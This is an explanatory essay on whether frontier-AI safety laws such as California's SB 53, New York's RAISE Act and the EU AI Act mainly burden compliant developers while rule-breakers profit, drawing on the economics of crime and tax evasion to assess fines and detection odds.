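# Do AI safety rules mainly burden compliant developers while defectors profit?

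## What does the claim say, and which rules and developers is it about?

AI safety rules are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities, publish how they manage the risks, and report serious incidents to a government office. These companies, called frontier developers, are few, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The European Union's rules for them began to apply in August 2025, California passed a law a month later, and the governors of New York and Illinois have since signed similar ones.

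A common objection to AI safety laws is that they burden the developers who comply and reward those who don't. A careful developer hires compliance staff, runs the required tests and holds a model back until the results are in, while a careless one skips these steps, releases its model first, and wins customers and investors. In the strongest version of the argument, the law leaves the public less safe than no law would, because it gives the lead in a dangerous technology to the developers least fit to have it. Honest taxpayers have long made much the same complaint about tax cheats. Economists have measured when the cheats gain, who loses, and which kinds of enforcement help, and their results are a useful guide to the AI version.

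### Four claims in one objection

The objection bundles together four claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting the rest:

1. Following the rules costs something that matters in competition, such as money, staff or weeks of delay.
2. Some developers escape that cost.
3. The developers that escape it gain at the expense of those that comply.
4. The result is less safety than there would be with no rule at all.

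The claim assumes that rules impose a cost on compliant developers, that defectors escape it, and that they profit as a result. Each of these needs its own evidence. A test that a developer would have run anyway is not a cost of the rule, so the cost depends on what companies would do without the law. Whether a defector escapes depends on what the law covers and how often the enforcer catches violations. A developer that escapes may still gain little or nothing, because the saving was trivial or because its customers prefer a supplier with a clean record.

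The claim about overall safety does not follow from the other three, as an invented example shows. Suppose compliant developers hold 90% of the market and a defector, meaning any developer that escapes the rule, holds 10%. The compliant developers' risk per unit of use is 1 without the rule and 0.6 with it, because the rule makes them test more. If the defector's risk is also 1, the rule cannot raise total risk, however many customers switch, because their use carries the same risk as before the rule.

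If the defector is instead three times as risky as the other developers were before the rule, total risk without the rule is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With the rule, and with a share *s* of the market moving to the defector, total risk is 0.6 × (0.9 − *s*) + 3 × (0.1 + *s*) = 0.84 + 2.4*s*. The rule therefore raises total risk only if *s* is above 0.15, meaning that more than 15 points of the market move to the defector. Market share is a crude measure of danger, though. If most of the risk comes from whichever developer first reaches some capability, a small shift in the technical lead could matter more than a large shift in sales.

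### Critics and defenders

In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act*, Frazier (2025), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, made a large part of this argument against an early version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. He expected a large lab to treat the fines as a cost of doing business, while the same fine could force a small lab to close. He also expected a short-staffed attorney general to pursue small labs, which have weaker compliance departments, rather than big ones with top lawyers. He argued that burdensome state rules would make bad actors more likely to move elsewhere or rely on foreign models. He concluded that the bill risked doing more harm than good.

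The dominant labs benefit in most of that story, and they may be obeying the law. The complaint is about entry barriers (anything that stops new firms from entering a market and competing away its profits), and a law can entrench big compliant companies without rewarding rule-breakers. New York also rewrote the act after Frazier's article. The final text has no compulsory audit, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which removes much of the worry about small labs. Its fines are also much smaller, which if anything strengthens the point about the cost of doing business.

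Other critics make a narrower version of the claim. Dean Ball, a policy writer now at OpenAI, wrote in the findings of a draft federal statute that a patchwork of state rules impedes competition, especially for startups and open-source developers. The same draft allows transparency requirements only for the largest companies.

Defenders of the rules describe the same race but draw the opposite conclusion. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, the act's sponsor, Bores, describes a Company A that spends six months on safety testing and a Company B that spends three and launches first. Company A loses market share, so it cuts its testing to three months in the next cycle, then to two, then to one. On this account, careless developers already profit without a rule, and a legal minimum would stop them. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* raises a similar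 worry, that companies that put safety first give the "bad guys" an advantage and may compromise on safety to survive. The two camps therefore disagree about whether a rule would bind Company B in practice.

Defenders add that the rules mostly write down what responsible companies already do. California's legislature wrote in its law's findings that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but that not all of them reported enough. New York's act makes the same point in almost the same words. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a CSIS study of nine sets of rules and proposals, found that the heaviest state bills failed and that the ones that became law mirror industry practice. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* quotes the RAISE sponsor as promising that the act would change little for most companies and would only remove a company's incentive to "cut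 corners or abandon its safety plan." The paper replies that safeguards built into a model are better at preventing accidents than at stopping someone who wants to build a bomb. If so, the real fall would be smaller than the one from 1 to 0.6 in the example above, and fewer defecting customers would cancel it.

If the rules do copy existing practice, they add little to a responsible company's spending on staff and testing, but they may still take away its freedom to stop. A company that tests by choice can cut back when a rival pulls ahead, and *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* points to a clause in Anthropic's own policy that reserved something like this right. Defenders of the law say its whole purpose is to remove that freedom. Losing it would also be what hurts a responsible company most if Company B turned out to be beyond the law's reach.

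Bores offers New York's cybersecurity rules as a precedent. The state imposed requirements on financial firms in 2017 and on any business holding New Yorkers' data in 2019, and Wall Street did not move to Delaware. This is decent evidence that firms will not leave a rich market over a modest rule, but weaker evidence about cheating, since a firm can stay in New York and ignore the requirements.

The law professor Salib (2025) gives a broader reply in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*. He argues that every law has under-resourced enforcers, vague terms and fines that hurt small firms more than big ones, so these flaws cannot by themselves be reasons to reject this one. That seems right, but half the public might evade one imperfect tax while nearly everyone pays another, and that difference in compliance is what matters here.

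Politicians and analysts who support the rules also argue for binding developers who might not comply voluntarily. Governor JB Pritzker warned against letting "a handful of actors" evade accountability when he signed the Illinois law, the Daily Herald reported. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

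### The rules as they stand in December 2026

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | Over 10²³, if able to generate language |
| Who has the heavier duties | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Varies with severity under the Code of Practice |
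| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 | The Act does not require one |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |

Only the Californian and European rules are in force today. New York's start date comes from the codified text on the New York State Senate website (2026), and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the two-stage start in Illinois.

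The three state laws share a core set of requirements. The text of SB 53, which AGORA's online archive of AI laws lists as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets them out. Anyone who trains a model above the threshold must publish a basic transparency report with each new release and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, a document explaining which catastrophic risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. It must summarize the results of its risk assessments at each release and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage, for instance because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or escaped its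 developer's control. Materially false statements about these risks are illegal.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before operating in the state and to pay a share of the new oversight office's running costs. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar filing requirement. Unlike the other two, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor's pay may not depend on the findings.

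The EU rules cover more models. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft or attack. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, though its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with providers as the preferred first step.

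The United States has no equivalent federal law. A Senate draft reported in September would create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies promised to write safety frameworks, but these voluntary commitments are not legally binding. The distinction between voluntary commitments and legal rules has since become less clear. California lets developers choose most of what goes into their frameworks but legally requires them to follow the frameworks they publish. In Europe the duties are compulsory, but signing the Code of Practice, which most of the relevant providers have done, is an optional way to show compliance.

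### Evaders, avoiders and outsiders

"Defector" covers three kinds of developer, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

An *evader* is a developer that breaks a rule that covers it. For example, a Californian company with a billion dollars in revenue might promise in its framework to check whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. When a release is running late, the team skips the check, and the company reports that it took place. The company has then violated SB 53 twice, by ignoring its own framework and by lying about the check. The remedy is to deter evasion by raising either the chance of catching the company or the penalty.

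An *avoider* follows the letter of the rule but escapes its burden, by staying under a threshold or by weakening the promises it has to keep. Suppose the same company sees the delay coming and rewrites its framework to drop the check. SB 53 allows this if the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A larger fine would not prevent it, because the company has not violated the rule. Lawmakers would have to redraft the rule, for example by setting minimum contents for a framework. They have already closed some gaps. The state laws count the computing power used for later fine-tuning toward the threshold, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting training into stages. The EU can also designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk.

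An *outsider* is a developer that the rule does not cover. An example is a foreign company that trains an equally powerful model and sells it only in countries with no such law, where the Californian company also wants customers. Not every foreign company is an outsider, since New York's act applies to any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. Bigger fines or tighter drafting in Sacramento would not affect an outsider. Governments could reach it only by setting conditions on market access or by making agreements with each other.

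Developers can also shift from one category to another. Tougher penalties make evasion less attractive, so some developers who would have evaded the rules may instead look for a loophole or, as Frazier feared, move to another jurisdiction.

Tax law, like frontier AI regulation, imposes a costly duty and relies largely on what the regulated party reports about itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes companies designing and disclosing their own risk management under SB 53 while the government checks their claims. *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that labs write their own protocols and that the penalties are untested. AI regulators, like tax inspectors, are short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160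 people for general-purpose models by 2030. A company that pays its taxes or runs its safety tests may also be competing against a rival that doesn't.

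## When does breaking a rule pay?

A developer profits from breaking a safety rule only if the violation is worth more than the punishment it risks. Economists have worked out when that happens for crime and tax evasion, and the same arithmetic applies to AI laws.

### Becker's model of crime

The basic model comes from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 paper *Crime and Punishment*, reprinted as Becker (1974). It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

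Suppose an offence brings in *Y*, the probability of detection is *p*, and the punishment costs the offender *f*. The offender ends up with *Y* − *f* if caught and *Y* otherwise. Someone who is risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average result, will offend whenever *Y* is larger than *p* × *f*. A large company with many projects is probably closer to risk-neutral than most individuals are. Becker's *f* is the money value of the whole punishment, so for a company it can include lost customers as well as the fine.

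For a risk-neutral offender, a 10% chance of a $1 million fine deters exactly as much as a 1% chance of a $10 million fine. The second costs the state less because it needs fewer police and judges. Taken to its limit, this argument implies enormous fines and hardly any inspectors, which would suit an AI regulator with a small staff.

However, Becker did not think real offenders were risk-neutral. He cited two studies of serious crime in the United States in which a higher chance of conviction usually reduced offending more than a proportionally heavier punishment did. In his model, this means the offenders liked risk. Such offenders are a poor guide to how AI companies behave, but the result is a reason not to assume that a large fine can fully make up for a small chance of paying it.

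### The tax version

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied Becker's model to income tax in 1972. Let *t* be the tax rate, *p* the probability that the tax office finds hidden income, and π the share of that income the taxpayer must then hand over. Hiding a dollar saves *t* and carries an expected penalty of *p* × π, so it pays to hide some income if *p* × π is below *t*. A cautious taxpayer will then hide less than a bold one, but both will hide something, because the risk on the first few dollars is tiny.

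In 1974 Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out that many countries base the penalty on the unpaid tax, not the hidden income. If a cheat is caught with probability *p* and must then pay *F* times the evaded tax, hiding a dollar saves *t* and costs an average of *p* × *F* × *t*. The tax rate *t* cancels out, so evasion pays on average whenever *p* × *F* is below 1.

With Yitzhaki's correction, higher taxes lead to less cheating in the model, the opposite of what most people would guess. A higher rate raises the penalty in proportion to the saving, so the gamble is no more attractive than before. But the higher rate also leaves the taxpayer poorer, and economists usually assume that poorer people are less willing to risk a given sum.

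Suppose a taxpayer earns $100,000, values each 1% of income equally, and faces *p* = 0.45 and *F* = 2. This person does best by hiding $40,000 at a tax rate of 20%, but only $15,000 at 40%. Studies of real taxpayers have tended to find instead that evasion rises with tax rates, so few economists think the prediction describes how people behave.

For AI rules, it matters whether the penalty grows with the gain from breaking the rule. A penalty tied to the amount evaded does, but a fixed fine does not. If releasing a model three weeks early is worth more each year because the market is growing, a fixed fine deters less each year.

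Tax theorists still use Yitzhaki's penalty. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) applies it to a model of firms that can misreport both their profits and their tax category. The lowest audit probability that keeps a firm honest is 1 divided by the penalty multiple, which is Yitzhaki's condition rearranged. The paper also allows for imperfect audits. If an audit finds cheating only half the time, the tax office must audit twice as often to get the same deterrence.

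With realistic numbers, the model predicts that nearly everyone will cheat on their taxes, yet most people in rich countries declare most of their income. Suppose the tax office audits 1% of returns and a cheat who is caught repays the tax plus 75%, so that *p* = 0.01 and *F* = 1.75. Then *p* × *F* is 0.0175, far below 1. Someone who evades $300 in tax has a 1% chance of paying $525, an average cost of $5.25. To make evasion unprofitable at this penalty, the tax office would have to catch 57% of cheats. People who comply anyway either face a much higher chance of detection than the audit rate or care about something besides the expected fine. The calculations below therefore show when a violation would be profitable, not when a company would commit one.

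### What the AI laws charge

California's SB 53 sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Under the text in AGORA, only the state's Attorney General can sue for them. That text has no rule for counting violations, so a company that ignored its own safety framework for six months might have committed one violation or 180, one for each day. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for smaller developers that fail to file their transparency or incident reports.

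New York's fines will be similar when its law takes effect in January. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, reprinted by Public.Law, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. It creates no right for private citizens to sue.

Both states started with higher maximum penalties. California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set the maximum at 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

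Lawyers disagree about whether the surviving penalties are large. A column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called New York's stakes "modest". Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) called California's $1 million a high ceiling that is likely to encourage companies to comply. Both can be right, because some duties cost much more to meet than others. Publishing a document that already exists costs almost nothing, so even a 10% chance of a $1 million fine is a good reason to do it. The same risk may not be enough to make a developer hold back a finished model for three weeks of testing.

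The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover if turnover exceeds €500 million. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the enforcement powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the market. It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information; otherwise, a company with something to hide could simply decline to answer.

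Federal law could replace the state fines. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would require independent audits, incident reports and risk-management frameworks, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). As of mid-September, no AI bill had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), so any federal penalty remains a proposal.

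Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the FRONTIER Act with a draft that Anthropic has circulated in Congress. Both would override the California, New York and Illinois laws, including their penalties. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a dangerous model, and the court would have to weigh the harm to the developer. The risk of losing a whole release could deter a company far more than a fine, so the difficulty of getting such an order also affects deterrence.

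### A violation worth $50 million

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual turnover can gain $50 million by breaking a safety rule, perhaps by skipping a test and releasing a model early. That sum is plausible, since it is 13% of the roughly $385 million the company takes in each week. The table shows how likely punishment must be before the violation becomes unprofitable.

| Penalty | Amount | Detection probability needed |
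|---|---|---|
| California maximum, one violation | $1 million | None is high enough |
| New York maximum, repeat violation | $3 million | None is high enough |
| New York's original maximum, repeat violation | $30 million | None is high enough |
| SB 1047, first violation, if the computing power cost $1 billion | $100 million | 50% |
| EU maximum (3% of turnover) | $600 million | 8.3% |
| A tenth of the EU maximum | $60 million | 83% |
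| Confiscation of the gain plus $1 million | $51 million | 98% |
| Three times the gain | $150 million | 33% |

A $1 million fine would not deter this company even if the state caught every violation. It would pay the fine and keep $49 million, which is the "cost of doing business" that Frazier predicted for large labs. The amendments that cut the state fines made no difference here, because the original fines were also too small. The cuts matter for violations worth between $1 million and $30 million.

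California could reach a larger total penalty by counting many violations. It would need more than 50 if punishment were certain, and more than 500 if the chance of detection were 10%. The Attorney General might argue for that many, but a company planning a release would have little reason to expect it.

The EU maximum of $600 million is a stronger deterrent by comparison, since it would cancel a $50 million gain at a *p* of only 8.3%. But *p* is the chance that the company ends up paying. Suppose the regulator examines one release in four, spots a skipped test half the time, and carries two-thirds of those cases through to a fine. Then *p* is also 8.3%, so even a fairly active regulator would only just remove the expected profit from the violation.

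The regulator also has to impose a fine near the maximum. If it imposes only a tenth of the maximum, the probability of detection must be above 83%, which few enforcers of any law achieve. Delay also weakens the threat. For a company that discounts future money at 10% a year, a $600 million fine due in five years is equivalent to about $373 million today, which raises the required probability to 13%.

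A company's chance of getting caught also depends on how badly it breaks the rule. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a company that must remove people's personal data from a trained AI model on request. Thorough removal makes the AI model perform worse, so the company chooses how thorough to be. The auditor cannot see that choice directly and relies on statistical tests, which detect careless removal more often than nearly adequate removal. Similarly, a developer under a safety law could skip a dangerous-capability test altogether, or run a weak version and report that the model passed. Running the weak version saves less money, but the violation is much harder to prove.

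Turnover is also an imperfect measure of how much a company could gain by breaking a rule. A company with $1 billion in turnover and the same $50 million to gain faces an EU maximum of about $30 million, so the fine alone would never deter it. A fast-growing lab could easily be in this position if its investors care more about its technical lead than about this year's sales.

Losing access to the EU market would hurt more than a fine. If the $20 billion company earns a quarter of its revenue in Europe, it takes in about $14 million a day there, so a ban of about six weeks would cost it as much in sales as the maximum fine. The true loss would be a little smaller because the company would save some running costs. A ban also stops the company from profiting from the model in the EU while lawyers argue about the penalty.

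### Tying the penalty to the gain

Confiscating the profits of a violation removes an evader's advantage over its rivals once the enforcer proves the case, but it is a weak deterrent. An evader that is caught ends up where it started, and one that escapes keeps everything, so cheating is still profitable on average unless punishment is certain. Adding a fixed $1 million penalty barely helps, because deterrence still requires a 98% chance of punishment for a violation worth $50 million and a 99.8% chance for one worth $500 million.

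A fine of *k* times the gain works much better because it deters whenever *p*, the chance of punishment, is above 1/*k*, however large the gain. Triple damages deter if that chance is above one in three, and a fine of ten times the gain deters if it is above one in ten. This is Yitzhaki's condition with *k* in place of *F*. An AI law with such a fine would not need rewriting each time the market grew.

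The gain from breaking a safety rule is hard to measure. A tax inspector who finds a hidden bank account can calculate the evaded tax exactly, but the gain from skipping a safety test depends on how long the test would have taken, whether the model would have passed, and how many customers would have gone to a competitor during the delay. The company knows more about all this than the regulator does, and it has an incentive to understate the gain. If the court accepts only a third of the true gain, a fine of three times the accepted figure merely equals the true gain and deters almost nobody. Turnover is far easier to look up in the accounts, so the EU has a good reason to use it despite the poor fit.

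Becker preferred to base fines on harm. In his simplest case, where catching offenders costs nothing, the best fine equals the damage the offence does to everyone else. Anyone who still offends must value the offence at more than the damage, so society as a whole does not lose. If the enforcer catches only one offender in ten, the fine must be ten times as large to have the same effect.

This is a possible defence of the small state fines. If a skipped test adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 million, which is California's maximum fine. But the defence works only if violations are almost certain to be detected, and it relies on an estimate of accident risk that nobody can make with confidence. It also fails for accidents that would do more damage than a company could pay for.

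### Why lawmakers can't just raise the fines

A company cannot pay more than it has. If the state could seize at most $200 million from the example company, a $600 million fine would have the same effect as a $200 million one, and the detection probability needed to deter the company would rise from 8.3% to 25%. No fine could deter a company with less than $50 million to lose. Limiting the heavier duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as the three states do, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because a company can have large revenue and still be close to bankruptcy.

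Becker noted that judges and juries may also be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high, and that eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England seldom carried out the death penalty for less serious crimes, though the law allowed it. If a tenfold increase in a fine makes a court ten times less likely to impose it, deterrence does not change. California and New York both require courts to set the amount according to severity, so a company can expect to pay the maximum only in the worst cases.

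Higher fines also give violators more reason to hide. In *Catch Laffer If You Can*, Distefano and Reito (2025) model a contest in which taxpayers try to conceal evasion and the government tries to detect it. When the fine rises, taxpayers get better at concealment and the probability of detection falls. The government in their model has to lower the tax rate in response, and it collects no more revenue than before. That result depends on their assumptions, but more concealment is easy to imagine at an AI company, where staff might stop putting doubts about a model in writing once $600 million was at stake.

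Large fines can also harm companies that follow the rules. Safety laws use words such as "reasonable" and "material", and a careful developer cannot be sure that a regulator will interpret them the same way. Suppose it sees a 5% chance of being fined despite adequate testing. A $1 million fine then has an expected cost of $50,000, while a $600 million fine has an expected cost of $30 million. The company would rationally spend up to that much on extra tests, lawyers and delay to eliminate the risk. Some of the extra testing might be useful, but the rest of the spending is a burden that the penalty adds to the cost of complying with the duty itself.

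Lawmakers can reduce this effect by making the rules clearer or by protecting honest mistakes. California partly protected honest mistakes by exempting statements about risk that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The exemption also helps evaders, since a company that misled the public can claim it believed what it wrote.

Laws that penalize a company for breaking its own framework also discourage it from making firm commitments, and larger fines discourage it more. A developer facing a $600 million fine has good reason to replace "we will run this test before every release" with "we will consider appropriate testing", which is nearly impossible to violate. Raising the fine would then lead a company that would have broken its commitments to weaken them instead, and the public would learn less about what the company does.

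## Do people and firms that dodge taxes gain at the expense of those that pay?

A company that gets away with breaking a rule saves money, but the saving does not always hurt its rivals. The company might hand the money to its shareholders and change nothing else. Competition from other dodgers might force it to pass the saving on to customers. Or it might cut its prices and take business from companies that obey the rule, which is the outcome critics of AI safety laws have in mind.

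Tax economists also distinguish evaders from avoiders. A shop that hides cash sales evades tax, while a multinational that books its profits in a low-tax country usually avoids it. Evaders are more often small firms and hide what they do, so most research on who gains from evasion uses models and laboratory experiments. Large companies do much of the avoiding, and their accounts show roughly how much tax they pay.

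### Evaders share the gain with their customers

Tax evaders usually gain less than the full amount of tax they avoid, James Alm and Matthias Kasper argue in a review for IZA World of Labor. Suppose a home care worker stops declaring income. The job now pays better than similar taxed work, so other people move into it, and the competition pushes fees down. Families then pay less for care, and the carers may end up little better off than before.

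Alm and Kasper review a model with two households, one rich and one poor, and two sectors, one that pays tax and one that evades it. Its figures are typical of a developing country. Workers and capital move into the evading sector and its prices fall, so the evading household keeps only 75.3% to 78.2% of its initial gain. Its welfare is 1.1% to 3.4% higher than if it had paid. Alm and Kasper stress how small that benefit is, but an evader who keeps three-quarters of the gain still has a good reason to evade.

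How much of the gain an evader keeps depends on how easily others can start evading too. The evader keeps all of it if nobody else can enter, as in an occupation with strict licensing. Customers get nearly all of it if a large pool of workers has no alternative to untaxed jobs. In another model in the review, which includes firms that evade sales tax, firms with market power keep the benefit. No model yet combines uncertain detection, different degrees of competition and the full set of price changes across markets, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real economy.

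Two laboratory experiments tested the mechanism on people using small amounts of real money. Doerrenberg and Duncan (2019), in *How Does Firm Tax Evasion Affect Prices?*, set up markets in Cologne in which five buyers and five sellers traded an imaginary good. Sellers owed a tax of 10 on each unit. In half of the markets the computer collected it automatically. In the others sellers declared their own sales, faced a 10% chance of an audit, and paid double the evaded tax if caught. By Yitzhaki's condition, evasion paid well because *p* × *F* was only 0.2, and 13 of the 20 sellers hid every sale.

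*Bearing the burden* (Kotakorpi, Nurminen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 300 participants in Finland. The tax was 40, and the audit odds and penalty were the same. Sellers in Finland declared 28% of their sales, compared with about 7% in Cologne.

| | Doerrenberg and Duncan | Kotakorpi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tax due per unit | 10 | 40 |
| Average tax per unit when sellers could evade, including fines | 2.56 | 15.4 |
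| Price when nobody could evade | 54.36 | 177.7 |
| Price when sellers could evade | 51.65 | 169.1 |
| Fall in price as a share of the fall in tax | 36% | 35% |

Evasion lowered prices in both experiments, but buyers received only about a third of the tax saving. Standard theory predicted half, given the costs and values the experimenters had set. In Cologne, sellers' total income rose by 363.5 and buyers' by 214.5.

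Doerrenberg and Duncan suspected that sellers wanted compensation for the risk of an audit. They tested this by running extra markets in which sellers received a guaranteed tax credit that cut the tax by about as much as evasion had. The price fell further, to 50.09, and buyers gained more than sellers. This fits their explanation, although the price difference between the credit and evasion markets was not statistically significant. Kotakorpi and colleagues suggest that prices stay high for a different reason, which is that some people dislike lying or looking dishonest, and a very low price would be a sign that the seller was evading. If so, a seller who doesn't mind lying has an advantage over one who does.

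The Finnish markets are the better guide to what happens to honest firms because more of the sellers declared sales. At the average price of 169.1, sellers kept 129.1 after tax on a declared sale and an average of 161.1 on a hidden one, after allowing for audits and fines. In markets where nobody could evade, every seller kept 137.7. Honest sellers therefore lost 8.6 per unit, or about 6%, because of other people's evasion, while evaders gained 23.4. When the experimenters let buyers report their purchases at no cost, sellers declared 88% of sales and the price went back up to 177.7, which removed the honest sellers' loss.

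Laboratory sessions last about two hours, too short to show how thinner margins affect an honest firm over several years. Bobbio's *The forgotten cost of tax evasion* studies those effects with a model of the Italian economy. In the model, a firm's chance of getting caught rises with its size, so evaders stay small and have little reason to innovate. They also reduce the profits of firms that pay, which then innovate less too. The model estimates that evasion lowers Italy's annual productivity growth by 0.2 percentage points, and that full enforcement would make large businesses innovate and grow by nearly 20% more. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including how strongly innovation responds to spending. Still, a comparison of today's prices would miss the harm from lost innovation.

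### Why a lower tax bill may not win customers

Most research on avoidance concerns taxes on profits, and a lower tax on profits does not by itself give a company a reason to change its prices. Suppose a company could earn $100 million before tax at one price and $90 million at another. It will choose the price that earns $100 million whether the tax rate is 25% or 15%, because 75% of $100 million is more than 75% of $90 million, and the same is true at 85%. Bajgar, Janský and Tuinsma (2025) prove this more generally in *Tax Compliance of Multinationals and Industry Concentration in the European Union*. In their model, a special low rate makes a company's owners richer, but its rivals sell exactly as much as before. In practice, a company short of cash might invest the extra profit, a possibility the model leaves out.

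Tax avoidance affects prices if the tax saving grows with each unit sold. Take a product that costs $100 to make and sells for $125, with a 25% tax on profits. An honest company pays $6.25 in tax on its $25 profit. Another company inflates its deductible costs by 10%, declares a profit of $15 and pays $3.75. It saves $2.50 on every unit, so it earns more from each extra sale than the honest company does.

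Martin, Parenti and Toubal (2023), in *Corporate Tax Avoidance and Sales*, show that such a company behaves as if its costs were lower. Let *t* be the tax rate and θ the factor by which it inflates its costs, so that an honest company has θ = 1. On a unit with price *P* and true cost *c*, the tax is *t*(*P* − θ*c*). What remains after tax is

*P* − *c* − *t*(*P* − θ*c*) = (1 − *t*) × [*P* − *c* × (1 − *t*θ)/(1 − *t*)].

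This is the after-tax profit of an honest company whose cost is *c* multiplied by (1 − *t*θ)/(1 − *t*). With *t* = 0.25 and θ = 1.1, the multiplier is 0.725/0.75, or about 0.967, so the avoider's effective cost is 3.3% lower. Its best price falls by the same percentage, from $125 to $120.83.

The effect on sales depends on how readily customers switch. At a demand elasticity of 5, a 1% price cut brings in about 5% more units. The avoider, whose tax saving is worth 2% of the price, then sells 18.5% more units. Because each unit is cheaper, its sales by value rise by less, about 14.5% (0.967 to the power of −4). The calculation assumes that rivals don't respond and that the company is too small to move prices in the whole market. Martin and colleagues show that avoidance still raises sales when a few large companies dominate, although the size of the effect changes.

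The formula also shows that avoidance does no harm to rivals if every company inflates its costs by the same factor, because all their effective costs then fall together and their relative sales stay the same. A company that pays its full tax loses only because others pay less.

Real companies can get the same effect through a subsidiary in a tax haven. Bajgar and colleagues describe a multinational that buys a component from its own subsidiary at an inflated price. Each component moves some profit to the haven, so the multinational uses more of them, charges less for the final product and sells more. It can also place its patents in the haven and pay the subsidiary to use them. That doesn't lower the cost of an extra unit, but it makes research cheaper after tax, so the multinational may pursue a project that a domestic rival would reject. If the project works, the multinational's production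 costs fall.

### What happened when avoidance became easier or harder

Martin and colleagues tested the idea on US listed companies between 1994 and 2017, with about 8,900 in the main sample. They compared the tax each company paid over four years with what the standard 35% rate implied, and divided the gap by the company's assets. They also had to account for the fact that large companies tend to avoid more tax anyway, because a simple comparison would mix up cause and effect.

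They solved this by using changes in how often the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, audited companies of different sizes. After removing the usual difference in audit rates between large and small companies and the changes common to all companies in a given year, they could see when the IRS was auditing a size group unusually often or seldom. Much of that variation came from fights in Congress over the agency's budget, which had little to do with any one company's sales. When audits were unusually rare, companies avoided more tax and their sales rose. A cut in tax equal to 1% of a company's assets went with roughly 5% higher sales.

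They also looked at two rule changes, in 1997 and 1998, that made it easier for multinationals to shift profits or disclose less about where they earned them. Sales of US multinationals then rose relative to those of domestic companies. This is weaker support, since world trade was also growing fast in those years and would have helped multinationals.

The audit result may have another cause, such as cheaper credit for companies of a particular size in the years when audits were rare. It also loses statistical significance when the researchers use six-year or eight-year periods and compare each company only with itself. Their measure of avoidance mixes illegal schemes with ordinary tax breaks, although the result held when they controlled for research spending.

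Tax avoidance had a modest effect on whole industries. The four largest companies' average share of their industry rose by about five percentage points over the period, and Martin and colleagues calculate that avoidance explains 0.3 of those points, or about 6%. In a few industries, including chemicals, it explains more than a quarter of the rise. They calculated this by putting the estimated effect on each company into their model, and did not directly observe customers leaving companies that paid.

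Bajgar and colleagues studied a rule that made avoidance harder. Since 2016 the EU has required multinational groups with revenue above €750 million to tell tax authorities how much profit they make and how much tax they pay in each country. The rule gave inspectors a way to spot groups that reported large profits in countries where they did little business, without raising any tax rate.

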